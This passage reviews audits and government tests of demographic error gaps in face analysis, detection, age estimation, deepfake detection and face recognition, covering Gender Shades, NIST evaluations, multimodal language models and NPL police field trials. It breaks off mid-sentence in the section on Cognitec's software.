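The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, or the share of "female" labels that were wrong. The reported figures don't fit this definition. In the South African photos, Microsoft's program labelled every man correctly, so all its "female" labels were right, yet the paper gives an error rate of 23.8% for darker-skinned women. The figures make sense if they are the share of women whom the program labelled male.

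A more serious difficulty is that almost all the lighter-skinned people were in European parliaments and almost all the darker-skinned people in African ones. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, which could have made them easier to label. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where 346 members had darker skin and 91 had lighter skin, and pose and lighting were the most consistent of the six countries. The programs mislabelled between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women there, and no lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could be as high as 10%, which is still well below the rate for darker-skinned women.

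The South African result makes it unlikely that differences between the countries' photos explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show that skin tone itself caused the errors. The researchers note that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. Separating these explanations would require changing one feature of a photo at a time.

### The follow-up audit and Amazon's objections

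All three companies updated their services within seven months of the audit. Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data and improved the classifier. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three services on the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

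| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The overall error rates of the three original companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's overall rate was 8.66%, and Kairos's was 6.60%. IBM's updated program still mislabelled about one darker-skinned woman in six.

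Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether publicly naming companies makes them fix their products. The results suggest that it does, since Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. But without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how much their programs had improved by then. The named companies also knew that auditors had used these portraits, which were on public websites, so their programs may have improved more on this set than on other photos.

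Amazon disputed the findings in a January 2019 blog post by Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division. Wood objected that the researchers had tested face analysis, which is separate from the face recognition that worried the public. He also said that Amazon recommended a 99% threshold for police use, and that the researchers had tested an outdated version. Amazon tested a newer version on more than 12,000 photos of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between ethnicities in how accurately the program guessed sex.

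Buolamwini replied that customers often keep using an old version after a vendor releases a new one. She also argued that if one of a company's face products is biased, its others probably are too. Amazon had the stronger argument about the task, because errors in guessing sex are a poor guide to errors in matching faces. But Raji and Buolamwini had measured a product that Amazon was selling, and a later version doesn't make that measurement wrong. Amazon's own test also compared ethnic groups instead of skin tones, so it didn't repeat theirs.

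The 99% threshold was advice for matching faces, and it's unclear that a strict threshold would make guessing a person's sex fairer. IBM's service was the only one in the 2017 audit to return a confidence score. Its scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. If a customer had discarded every label with a score below 0.99, the program would have made fewer errors on darker-skinned women but left more of them without a label.

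### Finding faces in degraded photos

A program can't analyse or match a face until a detector has found it. Face detectors also affect the tests, because researchers have used them to collect most large sets of face photos. As Buolamwini and Gebru point out, any systematic error in the detector affects which faces the set includes. If a detector tends to miss one group, fewer of that group's faces enter the set, and those that do are the ones that were easy to detect.

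Face detectors rarely fail on posed mugshots of black or white people. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested harder conditions in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They took 66,662 photos from four public collections and made 75 degraded copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They ran the five million images through commercial detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic ones, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face.

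The collections had no ground truth for where the faces were, so the researchers treated each detector's output on the undamaged photo as the correct answer. If a detector missed a face in both the original and the damaged copy, that didn't count as an error. The test measures how stable a detector's output is, not how accurate it is. A box that shifted between the two versions could also count as an error. The score averages results over several thresholds for overlap, from 50% to 95% of the two boxes' combined area, so a box with 80% overlap passes the lower thresholds and fails the higher ones.

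Across the collections, the detectors generally made more errors on photos of people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and on dimly lit photos. An earlier version of the test, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), gives the size of some of these effects for the commercial detectors, each from a single collection:

| Comparison | Extra errors | Collection |
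|---|---|---|
| Two oldest age groups with two youngest | about 25% | Adience |
| Masculine-looking with feminine-looking people | 20% | MIAP |
| Fitzpatrick types IV–VI with types I–III | about 25% | Casual Conversations |
| Dim with bright lighting | 60% | Casual Conversations |

These are relative differences, not percentage points. The detectors did worse on men, unlike the programs in *Gender Shades*, which did worse on women.

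The commercial detectors were more stable overall than the academic ones on all four collections, but their differences between groups were generally no smaller, despite the vendors' larger budgets. In a companion paper on age and sex, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) went further and concluded that the commercial detectors were always at least as biased as an academic one.

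These results make it hard to predict how a detector would perform with a particular camera. On the Adience photos, five of the six detectors did worst with random noise, but Google's did worst with snow. The researchers also added all the damage with software, and a real camera may underexpose dark skin in ways that none of the 15 filters imitates.

### Estimating age

Websites increasingly have to check whether their users are old enough, and many use programs that estimate age from a selfie. Developers submit these programs to NIST, which continuously tests them on about 11 million government photos from visa and immigration applications, arrests and border crossings.

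NIST reports two main measures. Mean absolute error is the average number of years between a person's estimated and true ages. The second measure is how often a program errs in "Challenge 25" checks, in which a shop or website accepts anyone who appears to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for proof of age. Where the legal limit is 18, the seven extra years allow for errors. A false positive is an underage person whom the program estimates to be 25 or older. A false negative is someone 25 or older whom it estimates to be younger. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report card for one program, gives these rates separately for each true age.

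The two measures can show very different gaps between groups. Suppose a program's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of four years in each of two groups of 17-year-olds. It overestimates ages by four years on average in group A and underestimates them by four years on average in group B. The mean absolute error is 4.7 years in both groups, but the program judges 16% of group A to be 25 or older, and only 0.1% of group B.

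*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in NIST's results, one program's false positive rate in a Challenge 25 check was 0.06 for 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 0.84 for those born in West Africa. A shop using that program would ask nearly all of the first group for proof of age and let most of the second group buy alcohol.

Average errors also differ by sex and region of birth, though by less. In NIST's first report, in May 2024, every program had larger errors for women than for men, in every collection of photos and every age band. According to Hanaoka's slides (2025), in *FATE*, women still had larger errors in April 2025. Among people aged 14 to 30 in good-quality photos from immigration offices, the average error ranged from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women.

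More recent programs have done better for some groups. In February 2026, a program from the American company ROC had the lowest average error of any submission for South Asian women (2.5 years), West African women (2.9) and West African men (2.5) (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). Each figure is uncertain by 0.2 years, so the 0.4-year gap between West African women and men is not much larger than its margin of error. In the May edition, the Slovak company Innovatrics brought its average error for East African women and men below 3.5 years.

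False positives have also become rarer. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* gives Challenge 25 false positive rates from 0.047 to 0.353 for the first six programs. By 15 May 2026, the lowest rate was 0.017, from the German company Dermalog, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That rate is for people from different regions combined.

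Men fare worse than women on some measures. In the same May edition, a program from Entrust had a false negative rate of 0.060 for women and 0.128 for men, so it wrongly judged men to be too young about twice as often. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (2026) reports that the ranking of programs changes with the demographic groups, image resolution and age threshold.

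A shop can reduce false positives by raising the challenge age, but it will then wrongly challenge more adults. Rijo reports that, for one vendor, raising it from 25 to 31 cut the false positive rate from 0.029 to 0.003 but increased the share of adults wrongly challenged from 8% to 20%. Comparisons between groups also have to compare people of the same true age. One program judged 20-year-olds to be 25 or older about 15 times as often as it did 14-year-olds, so a group with more people just under the limit would have more false positives even if the program treated everyone of the same age alike.

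Accuracy also depends on the photo. The programs did worse on webcam photos from border crossings than on office portraits of the same people, and NIST's regional figures come from portraits with plain backgrounds and no glasses. NIST also tested the programs on a decade of daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. All six programs in the first round overestimated his age by about five years. If a program consistently overestimates or underestimates someone's age, a second attempt will probably give the same wrong answer.

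### Detecting deepfakes

Deepfake detectors classify a picture or video of a face as genuine or fabricated. A false positive can discredit a real recording, and a false negative lets a fake pass as real.

*An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021) tested three detectors popular with researchers on sets of faces balanced by race and sex. Error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups. This is the largest of many gaps, so chance may have inflated it.

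The detectors and their training data were public, so Trinh and Liu could also look for causes. Most people in FaceForensics++, a widely used training set, were white. Many of its fakes put one person's face on somebody of a different race or sex, and they concluded that detectors had learned to treat such mismatches as signs of fakery. Detectors trained on another kind of fake, a blend of two photos, made systematic errors on some racial groups, mainly Asian women.

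Some fakes alter footage of real people, but newer programs can generate a whole face. For *AI-Face*, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million real and fake faces, including generated ones, and found that current fake-face detectors still performed unevenly across groups. Software labelled the faces by sex, age and skin tone. If it mislabels some groups more than others, as the programs in *Gender Shades* did, some of the detectors' errors will count towards the wrong group.

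### Testing without the code

An outsider can establish that a product made more errors on one group than another, on particular photos at a particular time. They don't need the vendor's permission, and the test can be cheap. Dooley and colleagues spent $17,508 on their five million images.

Finding out why error rates differ is much harder than measuring the difference. Microsoft changed both its data and its classifier after the first audit, and nobody outside the company could tell which change had helped. In 2017, Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", without the underlying scores, so Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't check whether the programs separated women from men poorly in some groups or whether the companies had set the threshold between the two labels in the wrong place. A different threshold might fix the second fault but not the first.

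An audit does not measure what happens when people use the product. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photos than on official portraits, but they did not test everyday photos. In an age check, the outcome also depends on the challenge age the shop chooses and what other proof it accepts. Customers may not get the same software that NIST tests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the submissions as prototypes.

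Auditors often don't know which version of a program they tested, so they can't easily tell whether their results apply to the current one. Of the three commercial face detectors that Dooley and colleagues used, only Microsoft's came with a release date. Testing the same photos again can reveal a change, but if the photos are public, the vendor may have trained its program on them. NIST avoids this by keeping its photos secret. But it depends on vendors to submit their software, while Buolamwini and Gebru could test companies that had not volunteered.

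## Large tests of face matching on stored photographs

Government agencies hold portraits of millions of people whose identities they know, so they can test face matching on a much larger scale than most outside auditors can. NIST runs the best-known programme of such tests.

### The 2019 report

Grother and colleagues published NIST's first full report on demographic differences, Interagency Report 8280, in December 2019. They ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government sources: police mugshots, portraits of people applying for immigration benefits, visa photos, and photos of travellers entering the country. The first three kinds mostly met portrait standards, but the border photos did not because they were taken quickly and in a poor setting. The mugshots were labelled with race and the other photos with country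 of birth. The analysis by birthplace covered 24 countries in seven regions.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Region or race | Immigration portraits: highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europe. Mugshots: highest for American Indians, raised for African Americans and Asians | Mugshots: highest for Asians and American Indians, lowest for black people. Border photos: generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
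| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women with most programs | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and old people, lowest in middle age | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

These patterns did not hold for every program. Several programs developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. The researchers chose not to average results across programs because an operator normally uses only one.

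The results for false negatives depended heavily on the photos. Black people had the lowest rates in mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had some of the highest in border photos. The police, unlike the border agency, had standardised their photography to suit people of all races. The mugshot result may also have little to do with race, because faces change with age and the groups may have differed in how many years separated their photos. When both photos were good portraits, false negatives were so rare that the researchers found it hard to measure any gap between groups.

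False negative rates also varied between programs, from below 0.5% to above 10%. A buyer who chose an inaccurate program could therefore expect larger gaps between groups as well as more errors. Other researchers had already found similar differences in false positives. Cavazos and colleagues, for example, tested four programs on a different set of photos and found about ten times as many false positives for Asian people as for white people.

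The report did not try to explain the differences. The researchers did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because they would have needed software to estimate it, and that software might also have performed differently across demographic groups. They also did not use surveillance video or photos from the web.

### Why the strangers are similar

NIST's results depend heavily on its choice to pair strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. In 2019, Howard, Sirotin and Vemury tested a leading commercial program for the US Department of Homeland Security. According to Grother and colleagues, pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing strangers at random.

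Random pairing would also distort comparisons between groups. In a pool that is 90% European, most of the strangers paired with a Ghanaian woman would be European, and a program would rarely confuse them with her. Her group's false match rate would look low because the pool contained few people like her.

Patrick Grother leads this work at NIST. His June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), charts false match rates among men aged 20 to 35 for software that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. The software falsely matched two men born in Ghana in about 1 in 1,550 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 9,000 for a man born in Ghana and one born in Jamaica, and no more than about 1 in a million for a man born in Ghana and one born in Poland.

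An annex to NIST (2019) charts each program's false match rates, first for pairs of people of the same sex and national origin, then for pairs who are also in the same age group. Women over 65 have a separate row because they often had the highest rates. Even pairs matched on all three traits are not chosen for resemblance, so the two people may differ in height or hair colour.

Same-group rates are most relevant when an impostor can choose whom to impersonate. Someone travelling on a borrowed passport would presumably pick one belonging to a person of their own sex and about their own age. A thief who finds a phone in the street cannot choose its owner, so a same-group rate would overstate the risk to the average owner. Apple puts the chance of a false match with Face ID at about one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

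### Verification today

NIST's verification test has grown since 2019 and now runs continuously. It covers more than 350 programs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. For each program, NIST divides people into 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes) and reports the lowest and highest false match rates and the ratio between them. It also reports the spread across all the groups, using measures such as the Gini coefficient. NIST compares false non-match rates only by region of birth.

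The Innovatrics program shows how wide the range can be. NIST ran it at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. These are three of the same-group rates:

| Group | False match rate | Compared with the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 | 2 times |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 170 times |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 460 times |

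The rate for the Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the Polish men. A bank that relied on the nominal figure would badly misjudge how easily one elderly Nigerian woman could pass as another. The two groups differ in region, sex and age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

Idemia, a French company, claims a much smaller gap. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that in 2022 one of Idemia's programs had nearly identical false match rates across demographic groups, which the company said was the fairest result among the 100 most accurate programs. The program also ranked fourth on mugshots and on border photos, so its similar rates across groups were not a result of poor overall performance.

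A highly accurate program can still have large gaps in false match rates between demographic groups. In the same talk, Grother asks whether the most accurate program is unbiased and gives the example of one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020, whose false match rates also varied widely by country, age and sex. He notes that some Chinese programs still have low false match rates on Chinese faces, as they did in 2019.

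The latest reports describe rapid progress in accuracy but less in reducing differences between demographic groups. In August, Singal (2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*) reported that the leading programs' results on the established tests were converging, and that developers were competing more on demographic performance and difficult photos. After the September update, Singal (2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*) reported that the leaders had changed but the disparities remained.

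False negatives are now rare on photos of reasonable quality. A program from Iris ID ranked only 112th in one test that compared border photos with each other, but its false non-match rate was 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update. Most of the remaining false negatives involve very poor photos, injuries, long gaps between photos, or children.

Age can matter much more than sex for these misses. Grother reports results for a program Clearview AI submitted in February 2024, which searched a gallery of 1.6 million people. When the gallery photo showed someone in their early teens and the probe was ten years newer, the program missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. It did best on people aged 30 to 60 in the gallery photo. Outside the teenage years, it missed women more often than men. Other developers' programs did much better, so these percentages do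 not apply to face recognition in general.

### Searches of a mixed gallery

NIST tests identification separately. Its demographic test uses a gallery of about 728,000 border photos of 350,000 adults born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. The probes are about 858,000 good-quality portraits of 654,000 people, some of whom are in the gallery. For each program, NIST sets a threshold that gives East European women a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 0.2%, then applies it to everyone.

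NIST highlighted contrasting results in slides dated December 2025. One program's FPIR was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. Roughly 40% of its searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery would return someone else. Another program's FPIR stayed within 3 times its rate for East European women. The slides also show a 19-fold gap between West African and East European women. In June 2026, Grother highlighted a result between these extremes, an FPIR of 1 in 16 for East Asian women.

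Some of these gaps reflect the makeup of the gallery, which has 3.4 times as many East Asian as East European women. Even a program with equal false match rates for both groups would therefore show a gap of about 3-fold if it compared the probe with every photo. NIST estimates an "implied" false match rate by dividing each group's FPIR by the number of its members in the gallery. This reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The 19-fold gap grows to about 50-fold because the gallery has few West African women. In NIST's own table of implied rates, the rate for West African women is about 4 times that for European women with one program and about 60 times with another.

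Twins and siblings can also cause false positives, but they do not explain the high rates for East Asian women. Grother's slides list identical twins as 0.3% of people in East Asia and fraternal twins as 0.9%, both lower than in West Africa and the US. Even if every twin had a brother or sister in the gallery, twins would be far too rare to account for a false positive identification rate of 1 in 16, or about 6%.

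NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out how to predict the FPIR for a different gallery. If nⱼ is the number of gallery entries from group j, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people in groups i and j falsely match, then the rate for people in group i is

FPIRᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ(1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ ≈ Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ × nⱼ

The product is the chance that no entry in the gallery matches. The sum on the right is a good approximation when the result is small.

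In NIST's worked example, a gallery holds photographs of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The program never falsely matches a woman with a man, and its false match rate is 100 times higher for women than for men.

| | Gallery entries | FMR within the group | FPIR | False positives in 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Men | 80,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.008 | 8 |

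When equal numbers of women and men are searched, women account for 96% of the false positives, although they make up only a fifth of the gallery. The exact formula gives women an FPIR of 0.18 instead of 0.2. The gap in FPIR is 25-fold, not 100-fold, because each woman is compared with only a quarter as many people of her own sex as each man is. If the same program searched a gallery of 80,000 women and 20,000 men, the exact rates would be about 0.55 for women and 0.002 for men, a 275-fold gap.

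The number of false positives also depends on who is searched. If a camera in the original example scans 100 women and 1,900 men who are not in the gallery, it will produce about 20 false positives for women and 15 for men. An operator who only counted the alerts might think the program treated the sexes almost equally, although each woman scanned is about 25 times as likely as each man to be falsely matched.

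If false matches are as likely between demographic groups as within them, as researchers generally assume for fingerprints and irises, everyone has the same false positive identification rate (FPIR) regardless of the gallery's demographic make-up.

### When the prediction fails

The formula treats a search as a series of separate comparisons. NIST says that most identification programs work this way, but a significant minority do not. Some of these adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search. If a probe looks fairly similar to hundreds of people in the gallery, they can lower its top score, so a face of a common type need not produce more false positives. Others arrange the gallery in a graph or index and compare the probe with only part of it.

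With some of these programs, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, although the formula predicts a proportional rise. Their gaps between groups can also be much smaller. The 2019 programs with no detectable gap included ones from Idemia and NEC, and Grother and colleagues listed Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as other developers with stable rates. The drawbacks of such methods are that an index takes time to build, deleting a person from it may not be simple, and a score can depend on everyone in the gallery as well as the two faces being compared.

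Another source of error is the assumption that false matches never occur between groups. NIST's charts show significant numbers of them between males and females aged 12 to 20, for example. The full formula can include these matches, but the simple division that gives an implied false match rate ignores them. This division works reasonably well in NIST's test only because the four regions are far apart.

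Operators often have problems setting the threshold because they tend to use one recommended by the vendor, who may have calibrated it on a different mix of people. If a group with a higher false match rate is common among both the probes and the gallery, false positives will be more frequent than the vendor promised. NIST advises operators to test the system on their own data and set the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. This limits false positives for everyone but increases misses.

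### Are the differences negligible?

After the 2019 report, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the press had exaggerated the problem. It pointed out that the differences were "undetectable" in some of the most accurate programs, and argued that nobody could have made such programs if bias were inherent in the technology. It added that the six developers of these programs included suppliers to the FBI and to the US border agency.

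Large gaps in identification searches are avoidable, but NIST's evidence for this covers only false positives, and only six of the 99 developers. In verification, most programs had clear gaps. Buyers also cannot assume that a highly ranked program has similar error rates across demographic groups. Grother and colleagues say that developers who enter NIST's tests compete mainly to reduce false negatives, which gives them less reason to equalise false positives. Six years later, NIST still found that the leading programs were very accurate but generally made errors at different rates for different groups.

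The association's other main argument is that ratios make tiny rates look alarming. It cites a program whose false match rates on mugshots were 0.1% for black women and 0.025% for black men. The rate for black women was ten times the rate for white men, which was therefore 0.01%. Only four of 116 programs tested on mugshots had a rate above 1% for any group defined by race or sex.

These rates are small for a single comparison, but NIST replies that they add up when a program compares a face with a whole gallery. The association says that many galleries are small, such as the 250 passengers on a flight. If all 250 people in a gallery belonged to the same group as the person searched, and the program compared the face with each of them separately at that threshold, the FPIR would be 22% for black women, 6% for black men and 2.5% for white men. Actual rates should be lower, because a real flight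 would have a mixture of passengers and an operator would probably use a stricter threshold. Few people boarding a flight could cause this kind of error, because almost all of them are on the passenger list. Nearly everyone scanned by a watchlist camera could cause one, because they are not in the gallery.

The association also questions whether NIST isolated the effect of ethnicity. It describes the main ethnic groups of Somalia and neighbouring Ethiopia as closely related, yet one of the most accurate verification programs had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in Ethiopia. The association suggests that photo conditions or errors in the records could explain the difference. This is a good reason to distrust the Somali figure, but problems with the Somali data cannot explain the gaps in NIST's current search test, which includes no East African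 countries, or the Innovatrics program's high rates for Kenyan and Nigerian women.

Finally, the association said that American police had used face recognition for more than a decade without it contributing to any known mistaken arrest. That is no longer true. Grother discusses two such arrests, of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

### Are NIST's photos too good?

Other critics think NIST's tests make face recognition look better than it is. NIST quotes an article by Canmetin and colleagues, who call its test photos "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". In a portrait that meets the usual standards, the head is turned no more than about five degrees away from the camera, while few people walking past a street camera face it that directly.

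NIST accepts that its photos do not show every possible fault, but says the criticism mixes up false positives and false negatives. False positive rates differ between groups even with excellent portraits, so the differences can be found without poor photos. Worse photos might widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the program, and NIST says researchers have not yet established which. It agrees that poor photos raise false negative rates and can affect some groups more than others.

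The critics are right about false negatives. The 2019 results for black people's mugshots and African travellers' border photos show that groups may rank differently by miss rate in one kind of photo than in another. A low miss rate in studio portraits is a poor guide to whom a badly placed camera will miss at night.

NIST's answer on false positives is sound within its limits, but an operator cannot use it to predict how large the gaps will be in the field. Grother warns that poor photos can also cause false positives. In one example, comparing a 32 by 24 pixel image with a larger one gave a high score for two different people. He also shows that false matches and false non-matches both rise as heads turn away from the camera. Tests on stored portraits can show that a program has a gap in false positives, and can help a buyer rule that program out. Finding the rates for a particular camera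 requires testing the program on photos from that camera.

### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, the kind of program behind many chatbots, accept images as well as text, so they can attempt face verification without being built for it. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested nine models that are free to download. They showed each model two faces, asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the faces were to belong to the same person, and used the rating as a similarity score. One model only ever gave one of two scores, so the researchers dropped it.

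The photos came from two collections. IJB-C, which includes video frames, provided 10,000 comparisons, many with several images of each person. RFW has 24,000 pairs, divided equally among African, Asian, Indian and white people. The table gives the equal error rate for four of the models, meaning the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

| Model | IJB-C, white | IJB-C, African | RFW, white | RFW, African |
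|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.5% | 4.7% | 27.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% | 9.2% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
| Ovis1.5-Llama3-8B | 30.4% | 32.7% | 49.2% | 52.8% |

None of the models came close to the accuracy of programs built for face recognition. The best was FaceLLM, the only one specially trained on faces. At a false match rate of 0.1% on IJB-C, it failed to match about three-quarters of the pairs of photos that showed the same person. All the models did worse on RFW, which the researchers attribute to RFW having fewer images of each person.

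The group with the highest error rate differed between collections. On IJB-C, white people had the highest rate with five of the eight models, while on RFW, African people had the highest rate with all eight. The IJB-C result alone is not enough to show that language models reverse the usual pattern.

The equal error rates also understate some differences, because each group's figure uses a threshold chosen for that group. With one threshold for all groups, the gaps could be far larger. FaceLLM's false match rate on RFW ranged from about 13% to about 61% across groups. Ovis had the most equal false match rates on RFW, with a Gini coefficient of 0.02, but it was barely better than guessing. On IJB-C, where the researchers could also compare the sexes, gaps between women and men were generally smaller than gaps between ethnic groups. At FaceLLM's equal-error threshold, its false match rates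 for women and men were within about 0.1 percentage points.

The test was too small to measure the low false match rates that secure systems need. Only about 670 of the IJB-C comparisons were between two African faces. Even if all of them had paired two different people, a false match rate of 0.1% would have produced fewer than one error on average. The test was small partly because each model took about 20 days on a powerful graphics processor to complete the IJB-C comparisons. The researchers also used only one wording of the question, and the largest models they tested had about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). They did not test any of the leading commercial models, which may have quite different error rates.

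## Trials with recruited people in laboratories and streets

Unlike tests on stored portraits, trials with recruited people include a working camera. Volunteers state their own age, sex and ethnicity and then pass in front of it. The testers know who each person is, so they can count errors from any source, including the lens, the lighting, the crowd and the matching program. The drawback is that few trials have more than several hundred volunteers, because the testers have to recruit, brief and photograph each one.

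### Cameras in the laboratory

In a laboratory, every volunteer can use every camera in the same room and light. The US Department of Homeland Security ran such a trial in 2018 with 363 volunteers and eleven commercial camera systems, and Cook, Howard and colleagues published an analysis of it in 2019. A single matching program scored how closely each system's photos resembled other photos of the same person. The researchers also recorded how long each system took.

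People with darker skin, as measured by reflected light, tended to wait longer and get lower scores. Skin reflectance predicted both results better than self-reported race did. Its effect on scores varied between systems and almost disappeared with the most accurate one. Since the same program scored all the photos, this variation must have come from how the systems took them. A buyer could therefore reduce the gap by choosing a better camera. The analysis covered only pairs of photos of the same person, so its results don't apply to false positives.

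The department has held later trials. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings of Essex Police summarises one from September 2022 in *Equality impact assessment* (2026), using figures from the supplier, Corsight. By those figures, Corsight's software identified 99.8% of people overall and more than 99.3% in every skin-tone group, whichever camera system took the photos, so the groups' hit rates differed by less than one percentage point. In two later street trials, the software identified 89% and 51% of volunteers, so the laboratory result was a poor guide to its performance outdoors.

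### Volunteers in a real crowd

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) collected its data in July and August 2022, at five police deployments of live face recognition in London and Cardiff. Acting agencies supplied most of the volunteers, and police cadets made up most of the under-18s. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports 405 people, but NPL's later reports give 401: 98 Asian, 111 Black, 168 White and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity.

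Most volunteers walked past the cameras ten times, among shoppers and tourists. They scanned a barcode after each walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when. The police watchlist did not include the volunteers, so officers would have no reason to stop them. The testers saved the video and later ran it against two watchlists of their own, using one that contained the volunteers' photos to measure the hit rate (TPIR) and one without them to measure the false-positive rate (FPIR). They ignored matches involving the public because they could not tell which were correct.

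Both watchlists also held about 180,000 police custody photos, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. A watchlist of ordinary size would have produced too few errors to study. At an FPIR of 1 in 6,000, for instance, the volunteers' roughly 4,000 walks would yield less than one false positive on average. To estimate the rate for a watchlist a tenth of the size, NPL divides the measured rate by ten, which assumes that the program compares a face with each photo separately.

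The volunteers were easier to recognise than many people on a real watchlist. The testers asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and took their watchlist photos within a day or two of the walks, so the volunteers had not visibly aged in between.

### The first test: NEC

Mansfield tested NEC software that police in London and South Wales were using. At the default threshold of 0.6, the true-positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89%. The false-positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.3% with the full watchlist and an estimated 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000.

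The true positive identification rate ranged from 83% for Black women to 91% for Asian women. The difference between Black women and everyone else was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The rate differed significantly by age, from 84% for people under 21 to 93% for those over 42.

Crowding probably caused some of the age gap. Most of the youngest volunteers were cadets, who all attended on the busiest day, 16 July. On that day, the system recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of shorter volunteers. A program that is equally accurate for all ages when faces are clearly visible could still miss more teenagers if the camera were too low to see over the people in front, and a test on portraits would not reveal this.

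The equipment also affected the results. In Cardiff, temperatures reached 33 °C and the cameras failed. The replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles, and the hit rate dropped until the testers relaxed the settings for detecting faces. Relaxing the same settings in London raised the true-positive identification rate (TPIR) from 85% to 89%, but it also slightly raised the false-positive identification rate (FPIR) because some of the extra faces were of poor quality.

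At a threshold of 0.56, the system falsely matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers at least once, compared with 8 of the 98 Asian volunteers and 3 of the 170 White volunteers. At 0.6 it falsely matched only seven people, too few to compare groups.

Mansfield also estimated false positive rates for watchlists with the same ethnic mix as local arrests, using still photos of the volunteers. At a threshold of 0.56, with 10,000 London photos, the estimates were 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. With 1,000 South Wales photos, White men had the highest rate of any group, 1 in 32,000, while Black men had a rate of 1 in 84,000. These estimates are based on very few matches, but they illustrate how the make-up of a watchlist can change which group has the higher rate.

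### Searching with still photos: Cognitec and Idemia

In 2025, NPL used photos of the same volunteers to test two programs for searching police databases. The photos included selfies and snapshots taken indoors and outdoors, but the photographers generally retook any that were blurred or showed closed eyes. The results therefore apply to good photos of cooperative people, not to stills from security cameras.

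The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's software, which British police were using to search their national database. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared once the testers applied one:

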